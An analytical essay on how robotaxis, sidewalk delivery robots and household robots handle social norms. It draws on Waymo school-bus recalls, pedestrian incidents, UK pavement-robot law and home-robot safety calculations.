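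In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the urban planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball used game theory to predict a different problem. Suppose crossing first saves a pedestrian s seconds, being hit would be as bad as losing C seconds, and the chance that the car won't stop is p. Stepping out then pays if

pC < s

Most pedestrians wait for human drivers to pass because being hit would be disastrous, even though the chance of it is small. If a car always stops, that chance is zero and a pedestrian always gains by stepping out. Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to cross with impunity, which might make city streets more pleasant to walk in but would slow the cars down.

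The evidence since then doesn't test this prediction well, partly because the cars don't always yield. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in late 2024 the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* reports that Waymo would not admit breaking any law but acknowledged room for improvement. Ludwick's complaint that passive cars become disruptive fits Millard-Ball's theory, but Ludwick blamed the busy streets rather than pedestrians taking advantage of the cars. To test the theory directly, researchers would have to compare how often people step out in front of driverless cars and human-driven ones.

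More assertive cars give pedestrians a reason to wait, but they also make people less sure that a car will stop. On August 28, 2026, Ben Fisher was crossing a San Francisco street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell in the crosswalk. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that Fisher saw a Waymo start moving from the stop sign and rushed to put a stroller between the car and the child. The car stopped about 13 feet (4 m) away. Waymo says that its sensors had detected both pedestrians and that the car had stopped before Fisher moved the stroller. Maxwell cites no official finding on which account is right.

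The toddler may never have been in danger, because a car that has just left a stop sign at 5 mph can stop in about 1 m. Fisher couldn't know that, and didn't wait to see whether the car would yield, although it seemed to display a signal that it was yielding. A considerate driver waits until a small child is out of the crosswalk, which takes a few seconds and means the parent doesn't have to guess what the car will do.

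### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and stay stopped while children get on or off. This rule is easy to write as a formula, but Waymo's cars broke it repeatedly in the fall of 2025.

Waymo explained in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), why its cars sometimes failed to keep waiting for school buses. The company had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car drove on. Both rules were sensible, but the rule against holding up priority vehicles overrode the more important rule to wait for school buses.

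Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. Between November 5 and 17, it updated all 3,067 affected cars to prioritize staying stopped for school buses. Austin's school district alone documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Atlanta's public schools recorded another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

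The problem continued after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. These preliminary findings come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transportation accidents, has not yet determined the cause.

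In this case the car had applied the right rule before a person gave it incorrect information. A better design would not let one remote operator's answer override evidence that a school bus's stop arm is out. The car could ask a second person or wait, since an unnecessary wait takes half a minute, while wrongly passing the bus could kill a child.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry weakens an assurance given early in 2026 by Billy Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, that a patched fleet "shouldn't repeat the same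 error twice." However, the inquiry is not a finding of fault, and some later incidents may have had different causes, like the wrong answer in Austin.

### A child near a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old got out of a car in a line of traffic near a Santa Monica elementary school and quickly crossed the street in front of that car. A Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

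Waymo says the car slowed to less than 6 mph before impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (quoted in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). If so, the car's fast reaction probably prevented a worse injury, since a collision at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

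But in the model, the human driver is in the same situation, already traveling at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have been going slower. A car's braking distance is proportional to the square of its speed, and 17² − 6² is 253, which is more than 15² (225). So the braking that slowed the Waymo from 17 mph to 6 mph would have stopped a car going 15 mph before it reached the child.

NHTSA will examine whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school exercised "appropriate caution" given the school and the time of day. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency will also examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in posted school zones and elsewhere near schools.

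The norm is hard to encode because it depends on many weak clues. Few drivers would speed up just past the end of a school zone while parents were still dropping off children. A designer could keep the car at the lower speed for a block or two past the zone at drop-off and pickup times, and anywhere it detects several children or a crossing guard. The car would then sometimes drive slowly past an empty school on a holiday, but that seems a minor drawback.

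### Emergency scenes and closed lanes

A self-driving car usually stops when it cannot determine how to proceed. At an emergency scene, this can leave it in an ambulance's path. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation in which city leaders in Austin said that Waymos obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. During a San Francisco power outage in December 2025, many Waymos stopped and blocked streets, and the company had to suspend service.

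At these scenes, human drivers back up, pull onto a curb or follow a firefighter's wave, even when this breaks a traffic rule. A self-driving car needs permission to break those rules and a way to recognize who may direct it. Waymo told CNN that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but one blocked ambulance can matter more than thousands of uneventful trips. Designers should at least give emergency crews a quick way to move a stopped car themselves.

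Road works create a similar difficulty because a few traffic cones can override the lane markings and the map. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymos failed to respond correctly to closures once in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more times on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove around cones and through lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted its freeway service and then recalled the software.

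The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives two possible causes. The car may have failed to recognize the construction zone, or it may have wrongly prioritized avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The second cause resembles the school bus fault because in both, a sensible rule overrides a more important one. Waymo began updating the software on June 16 to detect and avoid these zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), which puts the number of vehicles at 3,871.

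In November 2026, Waymo issued further recalls because its robotaxis had driven into closed freeway lanes. By then, California's motor vehicle department had banned the company from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). A freeway ban is a cruder remedy than another update, but it works even if nobody has found every cause of the problem.

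### What crash rates and incidents can show

Waymo's crash record looks much better than this list of incidents suggests. In December 2025, the company reported that its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers, and a spokeswoman said they had driven 100 million driverless miles in five American cities. These are Waymo's own figures, and the comparison depends partly on which human drivers and streets it chose. But a difference this large is good evidence that the cars seriously injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

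The exact percentage is less certain, because serious crashes are rare. For example, if human drivers would have had 22 serious crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two, Waymo would have had 91% fewer. A third Waymo crash would reduce that figure to 86%.

Deaths are rarer still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or roughly 30 million miles. They argue that society will expect machines to be a thousand times safer, and that showing this would take about 30 billion miles of driving. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, showing this would take almost 290 years.

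They also point out that changing a single line of software could introduce a new fault, so in principle the count of safe miles has to restart. The school bus fault, for example, appeared with one software release, so millions of safe miles on earlier versions could not have revealed it. A long record is still some evidence of how carefully a company develops and checks its software, but it is weaker evidence about a newly installed version.

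Crash rates also leave out most breaches of social norms, including those that frighten a parent or delay a fire engine. Waymo says its cars caused no collisions when they illegally passed school buses, so those violations don't affect its crash rate.

Incident reports are better at showing why something went wrong. The recall filings identify rules in the wrong order, and the Austin investigation found a remote assistant's mistaken answer. But a single incident can't show how often a fault occurs, and people are more likely to report an incident if it involves a robotaxi. Reports of near misses would give a fuller picture, but an Arizona bill that would have required companies to file them failed to advance.

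To compare Waymos with human drivers around school buses, regulators need to know how many stopped buses each group encountered. The Austin school district counted 19 violations by Waymos, which would be a rate of about 1% if they encountered 2,000 stopped buses in that period and about 0.2% if they encountered 10,000. Human drivers also break this rule, as five did on January 12. Waymo's logs should contain the number of encounters for its cars, and cameras on the buses could provide the same count for human drivers.

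## Norms for delivery robots on sidewalks

Pedestrians work out who goes first with a glance or a half step to the side, without the lanes and signals that drivers have. A delivery robot has to fit in with people who do this without thinking, and with others who can't see the robot or can't step aside.

Most sidewalk delivery robots are small. Starship Technologies, for example, uses a knee-high box on six wheels that weighs about 35 kg (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024, *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*). The company says its robots have made more than 11 million trips (Warnes, 2026, *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements*).

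### What American laws require

State laws on sidewalk robots tend to limit the robot's speed and weight, require it to yield to pedestrians, and require brakes, plus lights after dark. They also tend to require the operator to carry liability insurance and label the robot with contact details, so that anyone it injures can reach the operator.

The limits themselves vary a good deal. These are the ones legislators originally passed:

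| Law | Top speed on the sidewalk | Other limits |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2017 | 3 mph | Testing only, with a person nearby, on sidewalks with 6 feet clear; three robots per company |
| Washington State, 2019 | 6 mph | 120 pounds without cargo |
| Pennsylvania, 2020 | 12 mph | 550 pounds without cargo |

A robot's kinetic energy grows with its weight and with the square of its speed, so an empty robot at Pennsylvania's weight and speed limits would hit someone with about 18 times the energy of one at Washington's. Weight also matters when a robot breaks down, because two people can lift a 120-pound robot out of a doorway but not a 550-pound one.

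Warnes reports that companies lobbied successfully to have Philadelphia's delivery robots classified as "pedestrians," with rights similar to those of human pedestrians. This helps at crosswalks, because drivers already know their duties toward pedestrians. But it doesn't determine who should yield when a robot and a person meet on the sidewalk, since two pedestrians have an equal claim to the space. The law needs a separate rule requiring robots to always yield to people.

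### Britain's plan to legalize the robots

Delivery robots were on British pavements (sidewalks) before any law dealt with them. The Highways Act 1835 bans "carriages" from pavements. Starship says its robots "are certainly not carriages" but accepts that the law creates a gray area. The transport minister, Lord Hendy, says in *Lord Hendy to Baroness Boycott on pavement robots* that the robots are probably "mechanically propelled vehicles," and that they are also motor vehicles if their makers intend them for the road, which legally includes the pavement. No court has ruled on this.

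In May 2026 another transport minister, Lightwood (2026), told Parliament in *Delivery Services* that the government had not approved any pavement robot operations. In July he said that existing robots operate in partnership with the local authority, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). But *Delivery robots on UK pavements, the legal framework* (2026), a letter from the pedestrian charity Living Streets, describes a robot hub that Starship had installed at a scout hut in Sheffield without telling residents or the council's transport and planning officers. A council official found it by accident while checking the building's access for voters, and the council opened a planning investigation.

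The UK government now plans to run official trials under its Regulating for Growth Bill. The government's *Regulatory Sandboxes* says the bill would let ministers temporarily change or suspend a law that blocks a new product, while regulators supervise the test. They could pause a trial if risks emerged, or make the change permanent if the evidence was good. The Department for Transport's *Delivery Services* (2026) promises detailed public consultation before any permanent rules, and says a key part of the trial will be learning how the robots affect vulnerable pedestrians.

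The charity Living Streets wants delivery robots banned from pavements. It cites a YouGov poll in which 60% of people said the robots should not be there, though Business Matters notes that the charity gave no dates or sample size. Living Streets' *My pavements are not for sale* puts the figure at "half." Both accounts report that four in five people expect problems for blind and disabled pedestrians. Miki Kuusi, chief executive of the delivery company Deliveroo, replied that it is easy to have such fears on paper, but that the robots blend in once they are on the street.

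The charity's better argument is about timing. In its letter it cites research on California, where Starship's early presence let the company shape the state's permit rules around its own machines. Something similar could happen in Britain if the trials only measure how well the existing robots perform. The government's guide for businesses lists ten steps from finding a legal barrier to selling the product across the country, and none involves asking pedestrians what they need. A council could correct this by setting its conditions before it picks an operator. Hendy (2026) says in *Delivery Services* that local leaders should control where the robots go.

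San Francisco and Britain both treat the robots as experiments, but San Francisco began by limiting where they could go and how many there could be. Britain has not yet published any numerical limits. Browne quotes Lightwood, in an earlier ministerial letter, as wanting the robots only on pavements "that are wide enough." The width needed depends on what the robot does when it meets someone.

### Yielding where there is no room

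Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide meets a wheelchair 0.7 m wide on a sidewalk 1.5 m wide. That leaves 0.2 m for the gap between them and the gaps to the wall and the curb. Split evenly, each gap is less than 7 cm, which is hardly any room for the user's knuckles on the wheel rims. In practice they can't pass, and one of them has to leave the sidewalk.

To yield to a wheelchair user, a robot has to leave room to pass as well as stop. If it pulls up against the wall before stopping, the wheelchair user has a strip 0.9 m wide beside the curb, with 10 cm to spare on each side. If it stops in the middle, it leaves 0.45 m on either side, which is too narrow for the wheelchair. Living Streets describes the resulting standoff, in which neither can get around the other because the robot's software keeps it on the sidewalk and the wheelchair user has no ramp nearby.

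To yield, the robot must leave the person enough width to keep going, even if it has to back up to do so. Reversing 20 m to the last driveway at 1 m/s takes 20 seconds, but waiting is much less of a nuisance for a wheelchair user than turning around. Starship's robot can also get over curbs by moving its pairs of wheels separately. Dropping into the road would free the sidewalk at once but put the robot in front of traffic, so designers should reserve this for quiet streets or for times when a person is stuck.

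On a narrow stretch of sidewalk, as in a narrow corridor, a delivery robot should ideally wait at the end and enter only if it can get through before anyone arrives from the other side. If the robot travels at 1.5 m/s and people approach at 1.4 m/s, it can clear a 15 m stretch in time only if the nearest person is more than 14 m from the far end.

| Length of narrow stretch | Time to get through | Distance a person covers meanwhile | How far ahead the robot must see |
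|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 7 s | 9 m | 19 m |
| 60 m | 40 s | 56 m | 116 m |

A robot can wait for a clear view before it passes a tree or bus shelter that narrows the sidewalk for a few meters. Waiting doesn't work when the sidewalk is narrow for a whole block, where someone can also come out of a front door halfway along, so the operator should leave such blocks off the robot's map.

A robot and a wheelchair seem to need at least 0.3 m between them and 0.1 m at each edge to pass slowly. Adding the widths of the two machines gives a minimum sidewalk width of 1.8 m. San Francisco's 6-foot (1.83 m) rule would just about allow them to pass.

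The clear width of a sidewalk changes from day to day. On English streets, Pelikan and colleagues watched robots stop repeatedly, for 30 seconds to over a minute at a time, among trash bins that residents had put out for collection. Scaffolding delayed another robot for a minute. A bin 0.6 m wide leaves only 1.6 m clear on a 2.2 m sidewalk until collection. The robot therefore has to measure the width as it travels, and the operator needs to know the collection day.

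### Wheelchair users and blind pedestrians

In the fall of 2026, the charity Living Streets published a video of a Starship robot colliding with Emily Green, an 18-year-old wheelchair user. Starship accused the charity of "selectively editing" the video and threatened to report it to its regulator. Green says the company claims she moved into the robot's path. She told The Times that she was heading for a dropped curb, the ramp from the sidewalk to the street, and that she doesn't "have the luxury of not using them." Warnes recounts the dispute without settling whose version of the video is fair.

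Even if Starship's defense is accurate, it may not help the company much. A wheelchair user near a ramp is likely to turn toward it, and a robot that passes between them will be in her way if she does. A pedestrian who saw her coming would hang back. A similar conflict arose in Pittsburgh in 2019, when Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, reported that a Starship robot waiting on a curb ramp had kept her from getting out of the street. A designer can mark every ramp on the map as a place where the robot may not wait. The robot should also stay behind anyone who might be about to use a ramp.

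Blind pedestrians may not know the robot is there. Living Streets says that white canes and guide dogs don't reliably detect the machines, and that a guide dog trained to keep its owner off the road won't lead them into the street to get around one. The charity is campaigning for a ban and doesn't give detection rates, so someone should measure them. Whatever the rates are, the robot should detect the cane or the dog's harness itself, move aside early, and make a quiet, steady sound while it is close.

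Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves, in *Making Sense of Public Space for Robot Design*, report that uneven surfaces, including ones built to make a place more accessible, can make public robots slow down or brake hard. The raised paving that helps blind people find a crossing is an obvious example. A robot that brakes there becomes an obstacle where a blind person is likely to be walking, so an operator should test its robots on every kind of paving in the area before deploying them.

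### The bus in Tallinn, and other injuries

At about 6 p.m. on October 26, 2026, a Starship robot rolled onto a crosswalk in Tallinn against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and the bus hit the robot. Up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

Starship said its robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents. The company sent its robots by other routes while it investigated. Rerouting removes the danger at that junction, but many others have illuminated advertisements. A more general remedy is to make the robot check the traffic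 as well as the signal, as most people do.

The city's transport company also accused the robot of leaving the scene. Starship replied that, according to its records, the robot moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes. Both accounts may be true, since several minutes is a short wait after a crash with injuries. The robot should wait until the police or the operator's staff arrive and release it.

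None of the injured passengers had touched the robot. A low weight limit would not have protected them, and a count of people struck by robots would leave them out.

Other reported incidents are still allegations. *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (KYMA, 2026) reports that a woman is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down in 2023 while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage. *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also mentions a New Jersey cyclist who says that a robot hit him and that he plans to sue.

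A handful of cases in 11 million trips is not a reliable injury rate, because the cases come from news reports, which probably miss minor injuries such as bruises, and the trip count comes from the company. To get a reliable rate, cities would have to make operators report every injury and collision as a condition of the permit, including those in which someone else had to swerve or brake.

### How passers-by make room

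Most encounters with delivery robots are uneventful, and Pelikan's team found that this is due in large part to people's efforts. Between August 2022 and March 2023, two members of the team spent three days following Starship robots through Milton Keynes and Northampton and recorded about 12 hours of video. Pelikan made further observations during a week in Tallinn.

People rarely paid the robots much attention, but they kept adjusting to them. Two pedestrians walking side by side fell into single file and squeezed past a lamppost. Another, caught between a robot and a post, turned sideways and lifted a bag out of the way. A restaurant worker setting out traffic cones around an open basement door saw a robot coming, pulled a trolley in, and waited for the robot to pass before placing the next cone. Someone interrupted a walk to press the crossing button for a robot. Pelikan and colleagues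 conclude that people in effect "grant passage" to the robots, and call this effort accommodation work.

The robots did not coordinate very well with the people around them. In one clip, a window cleaner stopped work and stepped aside to let a robot pass. A person would have hurried through, but the robot seemed to slow down, and the cleaner said "hurry up" and gave it a little kick. In another clip, a robot braked abruptly while crossing some markings on the ground, and the pedestrian behind it nearly fell over it.

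Like the online videos of self-driving cars, these clips can't show how common each kind of encounter is. The researchers chose which clips to present, all the robots came from one company, and nobody filmed the remote staff who monitor the fleet. The recordings are also several years old, so newer software may brake less abruptly. Still, the small adjustments match those in the Swiss, American and Korean crowd recordings, where people steered around robots much as they steer around one another.

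The later paper by Pelikan, Mutlu and Reeves also covers self-driving shuttle buses, where the helpers were often employees. Safety drivers moved parked bikes out of the way and carried clippers to trim grass that the sensors kept mistaking for an obstacle. Near one school, the shuttles blocked the road while parents were dropping off children, and the parents honked. The operators solved this by starting the service after the morning rush. A delivery company could likewise keep its robots off a campus for the ten minutes between classes.

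### Who pays for the help

One view is that delivery robots are now an ordinary part of street life. Pedestrians make room for strollers and delivery carts every day without expecting payment. People can also enjoy helping the robots. Anna Dobrosovestnova and co-authors have studied passers-by in Tallinn who helped delivery robots stuck in snow, and people in the English videos sometimes waved at the robots or greeted them.

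The opposing view is that the company is using bystanders' free labor. If each of Starship's 11 million trips took up just ten seconds of other people's time, the total would be about 30,000 hours. Someone with a stroller who is given room today will make room for somebody else tomorrow, but the robot mostly doesn't. Pelikan and colleagues stress that people can accommodate a robot without accepting it, and that "accommodation" suggests some give and take, which designers have to supply.

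A fair comparison would include the courier vehicles that robots replace. Double-parked cars and bikes on the sidewalk also delay people, but most of those people can go around them. A robot in a narrow place makes most people step aside, but it blocks a wheelchair user's route entirely.

Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* (2026) reports on cities exploring whether money and data from the robots could improve sidewalks. A fee on the robots could pay for ramps and wider paths, but it wouldn't help someone whose way is blocked by a robot now, so it can't replace a duty for robots to get out of the way.

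Designers can reasonably rely on passersby to help a delivery robot when only its customer loses out if nobody does. If a robot can't press a crossing button, for example, the customer's food gets cold, and people are free to refuse to help. But a robot stuck on a curb ramp blocks other people's way across the street, so it needs a solution that works when nobody is nearby, such as a remote operator who can drive it clear within seconds.

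Bystanders can also help a robot go where it shouldn't. In Los Angeles in 2022, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through a police cordon after a bystander lifted the tape for it. A robot should treat a cordon as closed until an officer or the robot's operator confirms that it is open, and it should turn back from a sidewalk full of paramedics even if there is a gap. Emergency crews also need to be able to push a robot aside, which is another reason for a low weight limit.

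### Signals, and a way to tell the robot to move

Starship's robot has white lights in front, red lights behind and an orange flag on a pole. These help people see where it is, but not why it stops. When a robot braked suddenly, Pelikan and colleagues found nothing on the street that would have led the person behind it to expect the stop.

For a pedestrian walking behind a delivery robot, how hard the robot brakes matters more than its lights. Suppose both are moving at 1.5 m/s, with the pedestrian 0.8 m behind. If the pedestrian takes 0.7 seconds to react and then slows at 2 m/s², they need about 1.6 m to stop. A robot braking at 3 m/s² stops in about 0.4 m, which leaves the pedestrian only 1.2 m, so they walk into it. A robot braking at 1 m/s² takes 1.1 m, and the pedestrian stops with 0.3 m to spare. The robot should therefore brake hard only for something it might hit, and slow gently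 when the only uncertainty is about a painted line.

People also need a way to signal to these robots. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a common protocol for robots, with messages such as "Who are you?" and "Get out of my way." With a common protocol, people wouldn't have to learn a different procedure for each company's machines.

When someone asks a delivery robot "Who are you?", it could say its operator's name, its number and how to reach a person. The law already requires most of this on the robot's label, but a spoken answer would also help blind pedestrians and anyone who can't read the label because the robot is driving away.

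"Get out of my way" is harder to carry out, because the robot has to work out which way the person wants to go and find somewhere to wait that doesn't block anybody else. It also has to decide whom to obey. If it obeys everyone, teenagers can keep it moving around the block for an hour, but that seems better than making a wheelchair user prove that she deserves to get past. Ambulance and fire crews could have a stronger command, a code that makes every robot on the block pull over and stay put. The code would have to be protected from theft, because anyone who had it could stop the whole fleet.

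### People who block or attack robots

Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor, stood in front of Uber Eats robots in Philadelphia for months to protest against companies that replace human delivery workers. In October 2026 she refused police requests to step aside, and officers arrested her for disorderly conduct, as PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026) reports. Marvin says she was protesting lawfully and will do it again.

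A court may have to decide whether someone who deliberately blocks a delivery robot was within her rights, but the robot's behavior shouldn't depend on the answer. A duty to yield to pedestrians is of little use if it lapses whenever the robot classifies someone as blocking it on purpose. From knee height, a protester looks much like a person waiting for a friend. The robot should try to go around at a comfortable distance. If that fails, it should wait a minute or so, then turn back and let a human handle the late delivery. It should never creep forward to make the person move.

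Attacks on robots can be hard to tell from ordinary impatience. In the English videos, a pedestrian grabbed a passing robot's antenna and pulled it, which anyone counting abuse would surely include. They might also include the window cleaner's kick, although he had just stopped work to let the robot through and may have been impatient. An operator that classifies incidents this way may decide that it needs tougher robots, when it needs robots that get out of people's way faster.

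Children are a special case because they are often just curious. In the English videos, some excited children blocked a robot while they looked it over. Brščić and co-authors found that children in a Japanese shopping mall sometimes went on to hit or kick a robot, so the researchers programmed it to estimate the risk of this and move toward adults before it happened. This makes sense in a mall, where a parent is usually close by. A delivery robot that did the same on a street would be relying on strangers to protect it, and it would be moving near excited children, who may run in front of it. It would do better to stop and stay still while a remote operator speaks to the children.

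## Norms for household robots

A household robot works among the same few people every day, under house rules they have probably never written down. It also sees and touches things they would put away before a visitor came.

### What is on sale or in trial

Robot vacuums are still the easiest household robots to buy. Dyson released three in one week of September 2026, priced from $550 to $1,200, as Davis reports in *Dyson's Latest Robovac Is Ideal for People Who Don't Care About Mop-Bots* (2026).

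Robots with arms are only starting to reach homes. Isaac 1, a legless machine that folds laundry and does basic chores, costs $7,999 (Ulanoff 2026, *Maybe robots don't need legs or fingers to do laundry*). The Nori A3 costs $1,688, but its maker planned to assemble just 100 in the fall (Ghoshal 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). 1X charges $20,000 for its humanoid, NEO, and planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of 2026 (heise online, *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*). The maker of Voxel, another two-legged home robot, is taking deposits for deliveries in 2028 or later (*Media Monitor* 2026).

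Some household robots do much of their work under remote human control. When 1X opened preorders for NEO in October 2025, it planned to have its staff steer the robot through most tasks, and in a Wall Street Journal test the robot did nothing on its own (Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*). Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) still described NEO as controlled by an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset.

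The company Sunday reports a very different result for its robot Memo. In the fall of 2026, Memo folded 1,860 pieces of clothing in 121 sessions across 20 unfamiliar homes, with no extra training for each home. It worked without remote control 99.8% of the time, and remote takeovers averaged less than three minutes, according to 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. If each session lasted an hour, the other 0.2% would be about 15 minutes, or roughly five takeovers. These are the company's own figures for a single chore, and folding clothes hardly requires a robot to carry anything past people.

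Buyers can't easily tell from advertising whether a robot acts on its own or a person steers it. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten robot makers' videos and found that three stated the robot was acting on its own, while none stated when a person was steering. Who controls the robot affects which norms it can follow. A remote operator will recognize a love letter on a desk and leave it alone, but the household still loses some privacy because a stranger has seen the letter.

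### Why homes are harder than factories

Engineers in a factory can control the robot's task, the layout and who comes near the robot, but in a home, children, elderly residents, visitors, pets and clutter are normal. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, makes this point in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) and adds that a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid.

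Ordinary objects can also combine to create hazards that nobody planned for. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot's arm can avoid hitting anything and still drag the pitcher off the table.

House rules differ even between neighbors. One family may recycle yesterday's newspaper while the family next door saves it for the crossword. Memo could fold shirts in an unfamiliar home because shirts are much the same everywhere, but it can't learn from folding them that the eldest daughter lets nobody into her closet. The installer or the robot has to ask about rules like this on the first day. Until the family answers, the robot should assume the stricter rule.

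### Hot, sharp and heavy things

A robot carrying a hot drink must not spill it on anyone, and stopping suddenly can cause a spill. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fixed robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees.

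A designer can calculate how full a cup can be without spilling when the robot brakes. In a cup 8 cm wide, braking at 1 m/s² raises the liquid at the edge by about 0.4 cm, and braking at 2 m/s² raises it by about 0.8 cm. Sloshing can roughly double both figures, so a cup with its top 2 cm empty should not spill during the harder stop. In the earlier stopping calculation, a robot traveling at 1.0 m/s that could brake this hard needed about 2 m of separation from a person instead of 3 m. Pouring less tea, or better still using a lid, therefore lets the robot pass a meter closer.

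When a robot carries something heavy, the height matters most. A 2 kg pan lands with about 18 joules of energy if it falls from 0.9 m, but about 6 if it falls from 0.3 m. The robot should carry the pan low, and never over a child on the floor. It should carry a knife in a closed box, or at least with the blade pointing down and away from people, and put it on a counter rather than hand it over.

A designer can encode these norms by attaching labels such as "hot" or "sharp" to whatever the robot is holding and having the planner set the speed, height and clearance from the labels. Choosing the right label is difficult because a hot glass looks almost the same as a cold one to a camera. The robot needs a temperature sensor in its hand, or a rule that anything from the stove or kettle counts as hot until there is evidence that it has cooled.

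### Around children

In 2026 a Unitree G1 humanoid robot was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, when a kindergarten boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. The robot struck him in the stomach, but he was reportedly not seriously hurt. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, also reports that in March a G1 had injured another child by swinging its arm during a dance.

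*Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended." If so, the fault was in a routine that continued when a child came within reach. Both injuries happened at public shows, so they don't show how often robots hurt children at home. But a home robot may also make fast movements, such as shaking out a sheet. During a half-second movement that the robot can't interrupt, a child running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m. If the robot's arm reaches 0.7 m, it should start the movement only if there is no child or hiding place within 2.2 m.

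The robot also has to tell children from adults. It should treat anyone it is unsure about as a child, because mistaking a child for an adult could cause an injury, while mistaking a kneeling adult for a child only delays the robot by a few seconds. In a home with a toddler, it should keep to its slower settings unless it can see that the toddler isn't in the room.

Sunday's own tests of the robot Memo included a child who came in to play with Legos beside it, according to humanoid.guide. The test is realistic, but a child absorbed in Legos is much easier to work around than one who wants to ride the robot.

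### Stairs and falling humanoids

1X's household robot NEO is 5 feet 6 inches (1.68 m) tall, weighs 66 pounds (30 kg) and has a soft body. Particle.news' *1x opens preorders for neo* reported that independent demonstrations showed problems with its balance, which 1X planned to address through software updates.

If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at

v = √(3gL)

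where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the robot's height. This gives about 7 m/s. The fall would release about 250 joules, roughly 100 times the energy of the same robot bumping into someone at 0.4 m/s. A real robot would probably bend its knees or put out its arms, and padding would absorb some of the energy. Even so, limits on how hard its arms may push do nothing about its weight landing on a baby.

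The robot can reduce the danger by making itself shorter. Kneeling at half its height would halve the energy of a fall and lower the speed of its head to about 5 m/s. It should therefore kneel or sit when it is idle or when a small child comes within about 2 m, a little more than its own height.

A robot falling down a flight of stairs 2.7 m high would release about 800 joules more than in a fall on level ground, or roughly four times as much energy in total. A legged robot should use the stairs only when nobody is on them or at the bottom. A family that can't arrange this should keep the robot on one floor. Wheeled robots are usually harder to tip over, but they still have to detect the top step.

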